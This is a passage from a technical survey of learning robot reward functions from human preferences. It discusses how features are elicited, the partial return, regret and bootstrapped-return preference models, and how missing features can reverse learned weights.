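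The researchers found 12 features in the conversations. The most common was whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, though participants often thought other features were more important. One person used only that feature, and three people used seven each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. On average, a pair shared 36% of the features that either of them used.

Several features depended on the order of events. Some people cared whether the agent cleared garbage before eating an apple. Others thought it acceptable to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had intruded first. If the agent clears one piece of garbage and eats one apple in each of two runs, but in opposite orders, a reward based only on the totals is the same for both runs. The four Driver features also ignore order, because each is an average over moments. A designer who expects order to matter has to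 write a feature for it, such as "cleared garbage before eating", and compute it over the whole run.

People disagreed about the labels as well as the reasons. Their agreement on the 50 recordings was 0.336, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement (the paper's discussion section gives 0.23). Blair and colleagues also trained one small neural network per person on 30 labels, and one pooled network on all 630 labels. The individual networks averaged 59% balanced accuracy and the pooled network reached 48%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers conclude that the differences between people are real and that more data won't average them out.

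The conclusion is probably right, but the pooled network's 630 labels cover at most 50 runs, because everyone labelled the same recordings. People agreed more often than chance, so a good pooled model should have beaten guessing. The network's failure to do so may partly reflect how little a network can learn from so few runs.

In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit. Agreement was higher, at 0.46. A pooled network that received a list of each dilemma's attributes did about as well as the individual networks, with 77% against 79%. People's criteria can therefore be fairly similar in one task and quite different in another, which makes the contrast between Driver and Tosser less surprising.

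Asking people which features they use can also change their answers. After participants explained a few judgements, a language model guessed which features they were using and suggested others to consider. Many participants said that the suggestions or the examples had changed their definition of respect. The final list of 12 therefore includes both features that people started with and features they adopted during the conversation. This may be fine for training a robot, since people may endorse the later definition more. A researcher who wants to know what people attend to unprompted should record their first explanations separately.

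### Asking for the reason behind a choice

The methods so far use conversations to find features. If the designer already has a list of features, a person can say which one decided their choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan asked people to compare driving clips and name the deciding feature. The list had seven features: distance to the lane centre, distance to the road edge, heading, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and not reversing.

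The learner needs a formula for this second answer too. It assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(person names feature f) = exp(β|w_f ψ_f|) / Σ_i exp(β|w_i ψ_i|)

Here ψ_f is the difference between the clips on feature f, and β measures how reliably people identify the right feature. In the first example, speed contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and closeness contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. With β = 2.5, the value the researchers used, the person names closeness 65% of the time.

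Anyone implementing this should check the signs. The paper's main formula takes the absolute value of the feature difference but not of the weight, while a later formula for estimating β takes the absolute value of their product. With the main formula, the chance of naming closeness falls to 20% because its weight is negative. The two formulas agree if the designer defines every feature so that higher values are better.

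The second answer shows which feature drove the choice, while the comparison alone shows only which side of a trade-off the person took. In the worked example from the section on inference, a person chose a clip that was faster but kept less distance. That choice left a probability of 0.44 that the person cares only about speed, 0.34 that they care about both features, and 0.22 that they care only about distance. If the person also names speed as the reason, these become 0.62, 0.32 and 0.07.

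In a small pilot study, Basu's team unexpectedly found that people compared clips more reliably when they also had to give a reason. The estimated reliability coefficient rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two clips whose rewards differ by 0.5, this raises the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 94%. Thinking about reasons may have helped, but the algorithm also chose different clips in this condition. It favoured pairs that differ on only a few features, which are probably easier to compare.

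In the main study, ten students answered 20 queries of each kind. The researchers then trained two rewards per person and showed the resulting driving in ten new situations. Participants chose the car that had learned from reasons 74% of the time. This is good evidence that adding reasons makes each query more useful. However, each query with a reason included two questions, so the study doesn't measure the benefit per question or per minute.

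People could also answer "I don't know" when asked for a reason. In simulation, allowing this improved learning, but having the algorithm account for skipped answers when choosing queries made learning much worse. For one simulated person, the algorithm gave weights close to the true ones a probability of only 0.23 when it accounted for skips this way, compared with at least 0.8 when it didn't. The researchers suspected that the cause was volume removal, their rule for choosing queries, but they didn't test information gain, another such rule.

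When people must choose from a list of seven reasons, they can't report one that isn't listed. If jerky steering isn't on the list, a passenger who dislikes it has to choose a different reason or skip the question, and a wrong reason may mislead the algorithm more than no reason. An experimenter could add "something else" as an answer and ask people who choose it what their reason was. If many people choose it, the feature list is incomplete.

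*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people leave out. People state preferences about individual features and describe what matters in their own words. The learner assumes that they mention whatever is relevant, so it infers that a feature they don't mention is probably irrelevant.

The method then creates extra training examples by swapping the irrelevant features between the two options. Suppose a person prefers arm movement A to B because A stays further from a laptop, and A also happens to pass 0.4 closer to an apple. The method adds a comparison in which A passes 0.4 further from the apple than B and is still preferred. The two differences cancel, so the comparisons give the learner no reason to put weight on distance from the apple. Peng's team note that such swaps may be difficult for text, where changing a passage's toxicity could change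 much else about it.

It is risky to infer that people don't care about a feature they didn't mention, because they may have overlooked it. The participant who missed the can hitting the table wouldn't have mentioned collisions, but may well have cared about them. People may also leave out a feature because it was the same in both options or too obvious to mention. Before treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant, an experimenter should at least check that it differed visibly between the two options.

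### Feedback in people's own words

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed people one trajectory at a time instead of two. The person watches it and says how to improve it, for instance "move farther from the stove".

To use such a sentence, the robot has to relate it to differences between trajectories. Two neural networks first learn to do this from pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. One network turns a trajectory ξ into a vector z(ξ), and the other turns a sentence into a vector u. If the sentence describes how trajectory B differs from trajectory A, training pushes u to point in the direction of z(B) − z(A). On new examples from two simulated tasks, the direction was right 83–85% of the time.

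When a person later says "move farther from the stove" about trajectory A, the robot treats this as preferring an imaginary trajectory at z(A) + u to A itself. It also infers that the person prefers this improvement to the ones other sentences would have described, since they chose to mention the stove rather than something else. In simulation, learning from both kinds of preference worked better than learning from either alone.

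The team tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Ten people gave 20 answers in each format, and in a survey they rated language 23.9% higher on average than comparisons. They also gave higher ratings to the movements the robot learned from language. Answering in language took 11.3% less time, even with typing, because people had only one clip to watch. But eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, and only six found language convenient. Another ten people tried a version that chose informative clips for them to comment on. They rated it 8.3% higher than random clips, but the improvement in the movements it learned was not statistically significant.

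This method still requires researchers to write features, because the training data depends on them. For the spoon task, they wrote features for the gripper's speed, its distance from the pan, and how well it picked up the spoon. They used these to determine which sentences described each pair, and a language model reworded the sentences. Participants could say anything, but the robot had learned about only those three qualities. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail with objects it hasn't seen in training, and that they have yet to handle remarks like "Be careful around that stove", which don't say what to change.

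In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the features themselves. Annotators watch two full runs, write down the qualities worth comparing, and choose the better run on each. A vision-language model then learns to score a run on any named quality, so "fast" and "speed" needn't be separate features.

In a task where a robot puts toast on a plate, annotators compared 295 pairs of runs and used 41 different labels. Many of the labels are synonyms, and Torne's team sorted them into six topics. Three of these, plating quality, hygiene and speed, were each mentioned nearly 295 times and together account for about 59% of all mentions. The team take the 41 labels as a sign that people judge robots by a wide range of criteria, but for this task at least, a designer would need only a handful of features. An engineer could easily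 forget hygiene, which distinguishes a robot that uses the spatula from one that grabs the toast with its gripper.

The table gives the success rates on the toast task and the averages over four real tasks, with 20 attempts per task.

| What the robot learned from | Toast | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements on each quality | 70% | 75% |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 0% | 33% |
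| Overall preferences, about as many labels | 10% | 34% |
| Imitating demonstrations and its own successful runs | 30% | 37% |

The third row shows that the gain doesn't come simply from more labels. When one run is hygienic but drops the toast and the other is unhygienic but keeps hold of it, the learner can infer little from an overall preference about what was good about the winner, but it can infer this from separate judgements of hygiene and toast handling.

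Of the real tasks, only the toast task clearly tests letting people choose the qualities. The researchers list the qualities for the other three as fixed in advance, so those results support judging features separately, regardless of who names them. The paper is inconsistent about folding shorts, because it also uses that task as an example of people changing their criteria. In early rounds, people mostly judged whether each fold happened, and later they judged wrinkles and alignment. If that pattern holds in other tasks, a feature list based on a clumsy robot's behaviour will be out of date once the robot improves.

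Torne and colleagues report that each label took a little over half as long to collect as an overall preference, because people give several labels for each pair they watch. At about five labels per pair, labeling a pair would take roughly 2.7 times as long as giving an overall preference.

Their method also avoids the problem of weights. The robot's instructions include a target score for each quality, and a user can change these targets without retraining the robot. But someone still has to choose the targets, because separate judgements don't show how much speed a person would give up for cleanliness.

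### Telling people what to attend to

Once a robot has identified which feature is uncertain, it can ask people to concentrate on that feature. Merker and colleagues use this approach after a person has demonstrated a task but taught some features badly. For example, the person might carry coffee carefully past a laptop but pay no attention to the distance from a bystander.

The robot sorts the features into three groups and gives the weights in each group a different prior before asking any questions:

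| Group | How the robot identifies it | Prior on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | Low variation in the demonstrations | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| Taught poorly | Relevant, but poorly controlled in the demonstrations | Flat, so all values start equally likely |
| Irrelevant | A language model votes ten times on each feature | Concentrated near zero |

The flat prior discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected feature. If the cup passed close to the bystander several times by chance, an ordinary learner might infer that the person *likes* this and then need its first few queries to correct that mistake. For each irrelevant feature, the prior is centred on zero, and its width depends on the vote. If the prior on a typical well-taught weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, a feature with eight of the ten votes for irrelevant gets a standard deviation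 of about 0.11.

The preference model then has a separate attention parameter β for each feature:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_i β_i w_i ψ_i))

Without any instruction, all the β values are equal. If the robot says it's uncertain about the distance to the bystander and asks the participant to focus on that, it sets β to zero for every other feature. Suppose clip A passes 0.4 further from the bystander but 0.6 closer to the laptop, and both weights are 0.5. With β = 1 for both features, the model predicts a 48% chance that the participant chooses A. With β = 0 for the laptop, the chance is 55%, and the answer doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the laptop.

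In simulation, the researchers used the true reward to score the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. Across 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features, the new prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in the scene with a stove, when the robot had poorly learned both how far to stay from the person and where to point the utensil. Ignoring only the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding the misleading estimates produced much of the benefit.

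The method depends on sorting the features correctly. If the robot wrongly classifies a feature as poorly taught, it discards a good estimate, starts from a worse one, and has to use queries to relearn the weight.

The instruction to focus had a less obvious drawback. With one poorly taught feature, performance rose over the first few queries and then declined. Each answer made the robot more confident about the feature in question, and that feature's weight grew. Because the weight vector can't be longer than 1, the other weights had to shrink. For example, if the weight on distance to the bystander reaches 0.9, the weight on distance to the laptop can be at most 0.44, even if the person cares equally about both. The answers can't correct this, because people are no longer comparing the two features.

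The team then ran a study with 12 people and the coffee task. Each person tried both the old and the new prior, with and without the instruction, and answered ten queries for each of two neglected features. The new prior and the instruction each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both worked best. With the instruction, people found the choices easier and reported a lower workload, about 17 out of 100, compared with 25 without it.

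The study shows that people can follow such instructions, but not that the method finds out what they want. The researchers told participants the task's four goals before each condition and showed them three good examples. They also gave the robot the correct sorting of the features and used simulated demonstrations. Participants were therefore helping the robot recover a reward the researchers had chosen, and the result doesn't show which features they would have used themselves.

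Participants also noticed that they were balancing the features less. One wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another had liked balancing the features without being told what to watch. When participants ranked the four versions, they showed no significant preference for those with the instruction. If people keep balancing the features anyway, setting the other β values to zero is also a mistake. When someone rejects a clip because the coffee spills, the robot will infer that they object to the distance from the bystander.

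An experimenter could limit both problems by using the instruction for the first few queries, then dropping it and making every β equal again. Later answers would show how people trade the neglected feature off against the rest. Merker's team suggest broadening people's attention in this way, but leave open when to do it and whether changing the instruction halfway would make the task harder to follow.

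## Deciding what a person's answer measures

Most clips end before the task does. Somebody comparing two clips might judge only what happens in them, or might also consider the situation each one ends in. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first car hasn't touched anything yet, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

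Even with the right features, the learner has to assume what kind of judgement the person is making. The assumptions in this section all use the same logistic formula and differ only in the number they put into it for each segment.

### Three ways to score a segment

The usual choice is the partial return, the sum of rewards that the B-Pref teachers compared:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The alternatives also need V\*(s), the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it makes the best possible decisions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use it to define the change in expected return:

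change in expected return = partial return + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state)

Regret measures the quality of the decisions. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and decides perfectly afterwards. The regret of a segment is then

regret = sum over the steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

Regret is zero for a perfect decision and positive for any other. Because lower regret is better, the logistic formula uses the negative of the regret.

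Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so V\* is minus the number of steps remaining. The agent starts five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2. The first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return model therefore gives each segment a 50% chance of being chosen, while the regret model gives the first a 98% chance.

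If actions have predictable results, the change in expected return equals the negative of the regret. The two differ when results depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 100, so buying one loses 0.9 on average.

| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −4 | 4 |
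| Not buying a ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buying a ticket and winning | 99 | 99 | 0.9 |

Someone who judges outcomes will prefer the winning ticket, and someone who judges decisions will tend to prefer not buying one.

The choice of model matters less for complete runs, because all three measures give the same predictions when two trajectories start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no randomness. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories for this reason, although this makes it harder to tell which steps led to the preference. Driver clips meet only some of these conditions, since they start from the same state but stop while the car is still on the road.

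### Which score predicts people's answers

Knox's team tested partial return and regret on a delivery game. A van moves around a 10 × 10 grid, earning 50 for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and some squares have a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that costs 1. Participants learned these values as amounts of money, played some practice rounds, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

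Each model's score is its average loss, the negative log-likelihood per answer. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57% respectively. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts people well. This is partly because participants could also answer "same", and no model can get a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

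A second test doesn't depend on the exact regret formula. The researchers took pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return and checked whether people preferred the segment in which the van's position had improved more. People did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in both of the groups large enough to test. This correlation would not have appeared if people judged only the rewards within a segment.

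The participants knew the whole map and had been told to maximise the van's earnings, which encourages looking ahead. A passenger who is asked which of two driving clips they prefer has no such instruction. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the rewards Christiano's team learned in 2017 partly reflected anticipated reward, a hint that people look ahead in other tasks too.

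Knox's team also learned rewards from the answers and checked the resulting behaviour. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal deliveries, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The partial return model had an advantage in this comparison, because the team had collected a second batch of answers only to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse results than moving at random.

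### What unlimited answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked whether each model would work with unlimited data. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers, covering every pair of segments, are enough to determine the best behaviour. For regret, the argument is short:

1. A segment with no mistakes has zero regret, and every other segment has more.
2. With unlimited answers, any reward that fits the data perfectly must rank the segments by regret in the same order as the true reward does.
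3. The segments at the top of both rankings are therefore the same, and they are exactly the ones without mistakes.
4. Together, those segments contain every best action in every state, so both rewards lead to the same best behaviour.

This holds whether or not the answers contain random errors, but it assumes that people really do answer according to regret.

The same argument fails for partial return, most seriously in tasks that can end early. Suppose the agent is five steps from the goal and each step has a reward of −1. Going straight there earns −5, and wandering for 20 steps first earns −25. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, going straight there earns 5, wandering first earns 25, and the best plan is never to arrive. But the two-step segments from the earlier example have all gone from −2 to 2, so the model predicts the same answers as before. The data can't distinguish a reward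 of −1 per step from a reward of 1. The regret model would predict different answers, because entering the goal would now be a mistake.

The first section described adding 100 to every trajectory's reward as harmless, but when a constant is added to every *step*, longer runs gain more. In a reward built from hand-written features, this constant is the weight on the run's duration. If all the clips are equally long, their durations never differ, so people's answers provide no information about that weight. Running every task for a fixed time, as Christiano's team did, makes the constant irrelevant.

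Partial return can also fail when people never make errors. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and the alternative is a certain 0. People will rank winning first, the certain 0 second and losing last. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although the gamble would no longer be worth taking. Random errors could in principle help distinguish the two prizes, because people make fewer errors when the difference in reward is larger. But the logistic formula predicts one error in about 60,000 answers for a prize of 11 and one in about 8,000 for a prize of 9, so no realistic experiment could detect the difference.

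The last gap concerns discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. If each segment is a single step, it contains no later rewards, so the answers are the same whatever the discount. Knox's team note that this applies to chatbots trained on comparisons of single responses.

### Reading regret as reward

If people answer by regret, much of the published work has fitted the wrong model, yet it often produced good robots. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. When a learner assumes partial return but the answers come from regret, it learns the optimal advantage (minus the regret of each step) instead of the reward.

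In the step-cost example, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will still go straight to the goal, since every detour lowers its total. The 2023 paper proves that, in general, using the exact advantage as the reward leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward. Training is also easier with the advantage, because the agent finds out immediately whether a step was a mistake.

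Errors in the learned values cause the trouble, particularly the unknown constant. If all the values are 0.5 too high, a step towards the goal earns 0.5 and a step away earns −1.5. Each round trip loses 1, so the agent still heads for the goal. If the values are 1.5 too high, the same steps earn 1.5 and −0.5. Each round trip then gains 1, so the agent goes back and forth forever.

The researchers tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the action it scored highest in each state. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method did better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total reward and whether the task was supposed to end.

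One fix is to continue a segment after the agent reaches the goal, adding steps that stay there and earn 0. A three-step segment that reaches the goal on its first step then has one ordinary step and two added ones, so a constant added to every ordinary step affects it less than a segment with three ordinary steps. People's answers can therefore limit what the constant could be. In tests on 30 grids, this fix moved the best action's score in each state closer to the correct value of 0, but didn't bring it all the way there.

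Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem and needs no further training. However, the advantage function is specific to one environment. If a road closes, a turn that used to be right may become wrong, while the reward of −1 per step still applies.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret depends on V\*, so the model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. But people may be wrong about how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot in a grid that should reach some treasure quickly. In trajectory A it takes one step to the left edge, and in trajectory B it takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A. A learning algorithm whose model of the grid includes a wall there, and which assumes the person expects the wall too, will infer that the person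 likes the left edge.

Their alternative is the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(last state)

Here V is whatever the person expects to happen next, right or wrong. The learner estimates both the reward and V from the answers, then trains the robot on the reward alone. The person's high expectations for the left edge go into V, so they don't affect the robot's goal.

The next table shows when an unlimited number of answers guarantees a learned reward that matches the person's goals. Marklund and Van Roy consider tasks that never end, so the constant that causes problems for partial return is harmless here.

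| How the person answers | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is the safest choice in this table, but it requires more data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with the same goal on a 5 × 5 grid, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 answers to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had to learn a separate reward and a separate V for each of the 25 squares. Hand-written features would reduce the number of unknowns. Learning was also faster when both trajectories in a pair ended on the same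 square, because V then cancels out. An experimenter can choose such pairs without changing the learning algorithm.

With a linear reward, a designer could approximate V by adding features of the last state and leaving their weights out when the robot plans. Some existing features may already capture part of V. In Lunar Lander, a person might care about the final distance to the pad as part of the goal, or because a craft near the pad will probably land well. The weight would look the same in both cases, but it belongs in the reward only in the first. Clips that continue until the craft has landed would help separate the two cases, since the person would have no landing left to predict.

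*SP3O* (2026) makes a similar compromise by adding the value of the last state and action to the partial return. Its method trains the agent directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

People's preferences can also depend on their beliefs about the robot's abilities. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but someone who prefers it may be training a clumsy car to drive off the cliff. They replaced V\* and Q\* in the regret formula with the values of the policy the person thinks the agent will follow. In their study with people, changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. It may therefore be worth telling participants how well the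 robot can currently drive.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can happen if the learner doesn't separate V from the reward. Suppose an agent in an ordinary state has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can move on to a goal with a reward of 100, after which it returns to the ordinary state. The best plan earns about 0.1 per step on average. Suppose also that the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5, because people like to see the agent close to the goal. Staying there then appears to earn 5 per step, while moving on still appears to earn only about 0.1. The agent therefore stays and receives a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

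The apparent conflict with the reassuring result about advantages comes mainly from what the learned reward can depend on. In the 2023 paper by Knox's team, the reward depends on the state and the action, so the learner can penalise *staying* in the intermediate state. In the example by Marklund and colleagues, the reward depends only on the state, so the learner can only make the intermediate state attractive. Many hand-written features, such as the distance to a target, also depend only on the state. If people reward closeness because it usually leads to success, a robot may learn to hover near the target. A feature for progress at each step is less vulnerable, because when the robot moves back it loses the reward it gained by moving closer.

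### Changing the answers to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model instead of looking for a better one. They used the delivery game and again taught participants the rewards, so they could measure how closely the answers followed each model.

They first displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it. This worked, but calculating these numbers requires knowing the true reward, so the method can't be used in practice. They then trained people to calculate one of the two numbers and use it to choose. In a third experiment, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They repeated this experiment with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. In this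 version, they replaced the partial return question with "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they meant to make people choose by the change in expected return.

| Intervention | Target | People (changed / control) | Answers closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
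| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
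| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the partial return model better but led to a worse reward. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems described above. Closer agreement with a model therefore does not ensure a better reward if the model loses information.

Regret training didn't carry over to a new game in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people out, and participants reported more difficulty concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, since people's answers fitted regret better without training than the other group's answers fitted partial return even after training. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge decisions by intuition instead of arithmetic.

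Most of these experiments used small groups. The significance tests also compare individual answers, although each person gave about 50, so they probably overstate the certainty. The researchers judged the last column by looking at performance curves, which makes it weaker evidence still. The wording aimed at the change in expected return unintentionally moved answers significantly towards regret, so it would be sensible to test a new question on a few people before using it in a whole study.

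A robot that plans with a learned reward works out the future consequences of its actions itself. If people's answers already include those consequences, the robot counts them twice. Asking people to judge only immediate outcomes is meant to prevent this, but it works only if they can separate what they like from what they expect it to lead to.

### When people interrupt a robot

A person who stops a robot and corrects it is also giving an answer, and the timing of the correction may be informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, compared two accounts of how the robot's behaviour looks to the person before they step in. In the steady-decline account, it looks a little worse at each moment until the person no longer accepts it. In the peak-and-drop account, it looks better and better at first, then gets worse.

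The researchers used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-jointed arm picking up and placing objects. For each account, they turned neighbouring moments into preferences. Under steady decline, for example, every moment before the interruption is preferred to the next one. A neural network then learned a value for each moment from four kinds of hand-written feature: the motion's alignment with a goal, consistency, progress, and how clearly it revealed where the arm was heading. For comparison, they also trained a network on what people did after stepping in, preferring each moment of the corrected path to the matching moment of the robot's original plan.

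Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values could identify the intended goal and predict how soon a correction would come. Lower numbers are better in both columns. The first column measures how far the predicted probabilities of the possible goals were from the target.

| Source of the preferences | Error in identifying the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.16 | 0.9 s |
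| Peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.1 s |
| Corrected path against original plan | 0.07 | 1.2 s |

Steady decline did better than peak-and-drop on both tests. Shuffling the learned values made both accounts worse at predicting timing, so the order of the values contains information. Steady decline's better results fit the idea that people keep track of mistakes, because regret can only grow during a run. But peak-and-drop also has to estimate when the peak occurred, and may have done worse because it is harder to fit. The researchers haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it isn't clear whether either account leads to better behaviour.

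When they replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of the same features, the error in identifying the goal rose from 0.16 to 2.10 for steady decline and from 0.07 to 1.57 for the corrected path. Identifying a goal is a different task from predicting a preference, but the features clearly contained information that a weighted sum couldn't use, which is a reason for caution about linear rewards.

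### The case for keeping partial return

Partial return's main advantage is that it is easy to compute. With hand-written features, the program calculates the feature difference for each pair once and can then multiply it by any weights. Regret is harder to compute because it depends on the best possible behaviour, which changes with the weights. The sampling method described earlier keeps 1,000 weight vectors, and using regret would mean solving the planning problem for each of them and for every candidate the sampler rejects.

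Knox's team reduced this work with an approximation. They took a set of policies and calculated in advance how much of each feature every policy would collect starting from each state. Multiplying these totals by a new set of weights gives each policy's value, and the highest value serves as the estimate of V\*. This worked for the six features of the delivery game, but it was still slower than using partial return. Choosing a suitable set of policies may be hard in a complicated task, and if none of them is good for the new weights, the estimate of V\* will be too low.

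Partial return also gave near-optimal behaviour in the delivery game once there were enough answers. The advantage result explains why it can work even when people are judging decisions. Partial return is a reasonable default for a study that uses complete trajectories, or clips of equal length from a task that runs for a fixed time. It is riskier when a task ends on success, when clips are short compared with the task, or when there are only a few dozen answers.

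The earlier test for missing features, which uses pairs with nearly equal feature values, can also check this assumption if the two clips end differently. In Driver, one clip could end with the car closing in fast on the vehicle ahead and the other with the gap widening. If people judge by partial return, they will split about evenly. If nearly everyone prefers the second clip, they are judging what happens next, and the learner needs either a feature for the last state or longer clips.

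## Diagnosing missing, irrelevant and correlated features

A learned reward can be badly wrong even if the person answers carefully and the learner correctly models how they answer. The designer may have left out a feature the person cares about, or included features the person doesn't. Two features may also rise and fall together in every clip, so the answers can't show which one matters. These faults often occur together, and collecting more answers of the same kind may not reveal them.

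### How a missing feature can reverse a weight

Suppose a passenger's true reward is

R = clearance + 2 × smoothness

where clearance is the distance the car keeps from other cars. The designer wrote a feature for clearance but none for smoothness. In the clips, cars gain clearance by swerving, so the clips with more clearance are less smooth. Write Δc and Δs for the differences between two clips in clearance and smoothness, and suppose that Δs = −0.8Δc in every pair. The difference in true reward is then

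Δc + 2Δs = Δc − 1.6Δc = −0.6Δc

The learner can use only Δc, and a weight of −0.6 on it reproduces the passenger's preferences exactly. The passenger likes clearance, but the learned reward is higher for driving close to other cars.

Suppose clip A has 0.5 more clearance than clip B and is 0.4 less smooth. The true difference in reward is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the learned difference is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, so both rewards give A a 43% chance of being chosen. Held-out clips from the same source won't reveal the fault, and further answers will only narrow the estimate of the clearance weight around −0.6.

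The wrong weight does harm only when a planner breaks the correlation between the two features. A planner can usually bring the car closer to others without making the ride smoother. Each unit of clearance it gives up then lowers the true reward by 1 and raises the learned reward by 0.6. *CIVIL* (2025) makes this point about robots that imitate demonstrations. If a cup always stands next to a bowl in training, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, which fails when somebody moves the bowl.

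In general, if the true weights are w₁ on the known feature and w₂ on the missing one, and Δs = bΔc, the fitted weight is w₁ + b·w₂. The same passenger can therefore seem to have very different preferences, depending on the clips:

| b in the clips | Fitted weight on clearance | What the passenger seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.6 | To drive close to other cars |
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing in particular about clearance |
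| −0.2 | 0.6 | Some clearance |
| 0.5 | 2 | A lot of clearance |

An experimenter can test for a missing feature by learning the weights again from clips of a different road. If the weight on clearance changes by much more than its uncertainty, a missing feature is a likely cause.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. Any variation in smoothness that is unrelated to clearance acts like noise in the answers and shrinks the fitted weight on clearance. If smoothness and clearance are independent and Δs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that weight is about 0.6 instead of 1.

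Allowing only non-negative weights, as Katz's team did, doesn't solve the problem. The best permitted weight in the example is 0, so the car would ignore other cars instead of approaching them. The restriction also hides the unexpected negative weight that might have alerted the experimenter.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) showed in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that a robot can infer the opposite of the true reward when it is wrong about which options the person considered. A reversed preference therefore doesn't always mean that a feature is missing.

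### Irrelevant features

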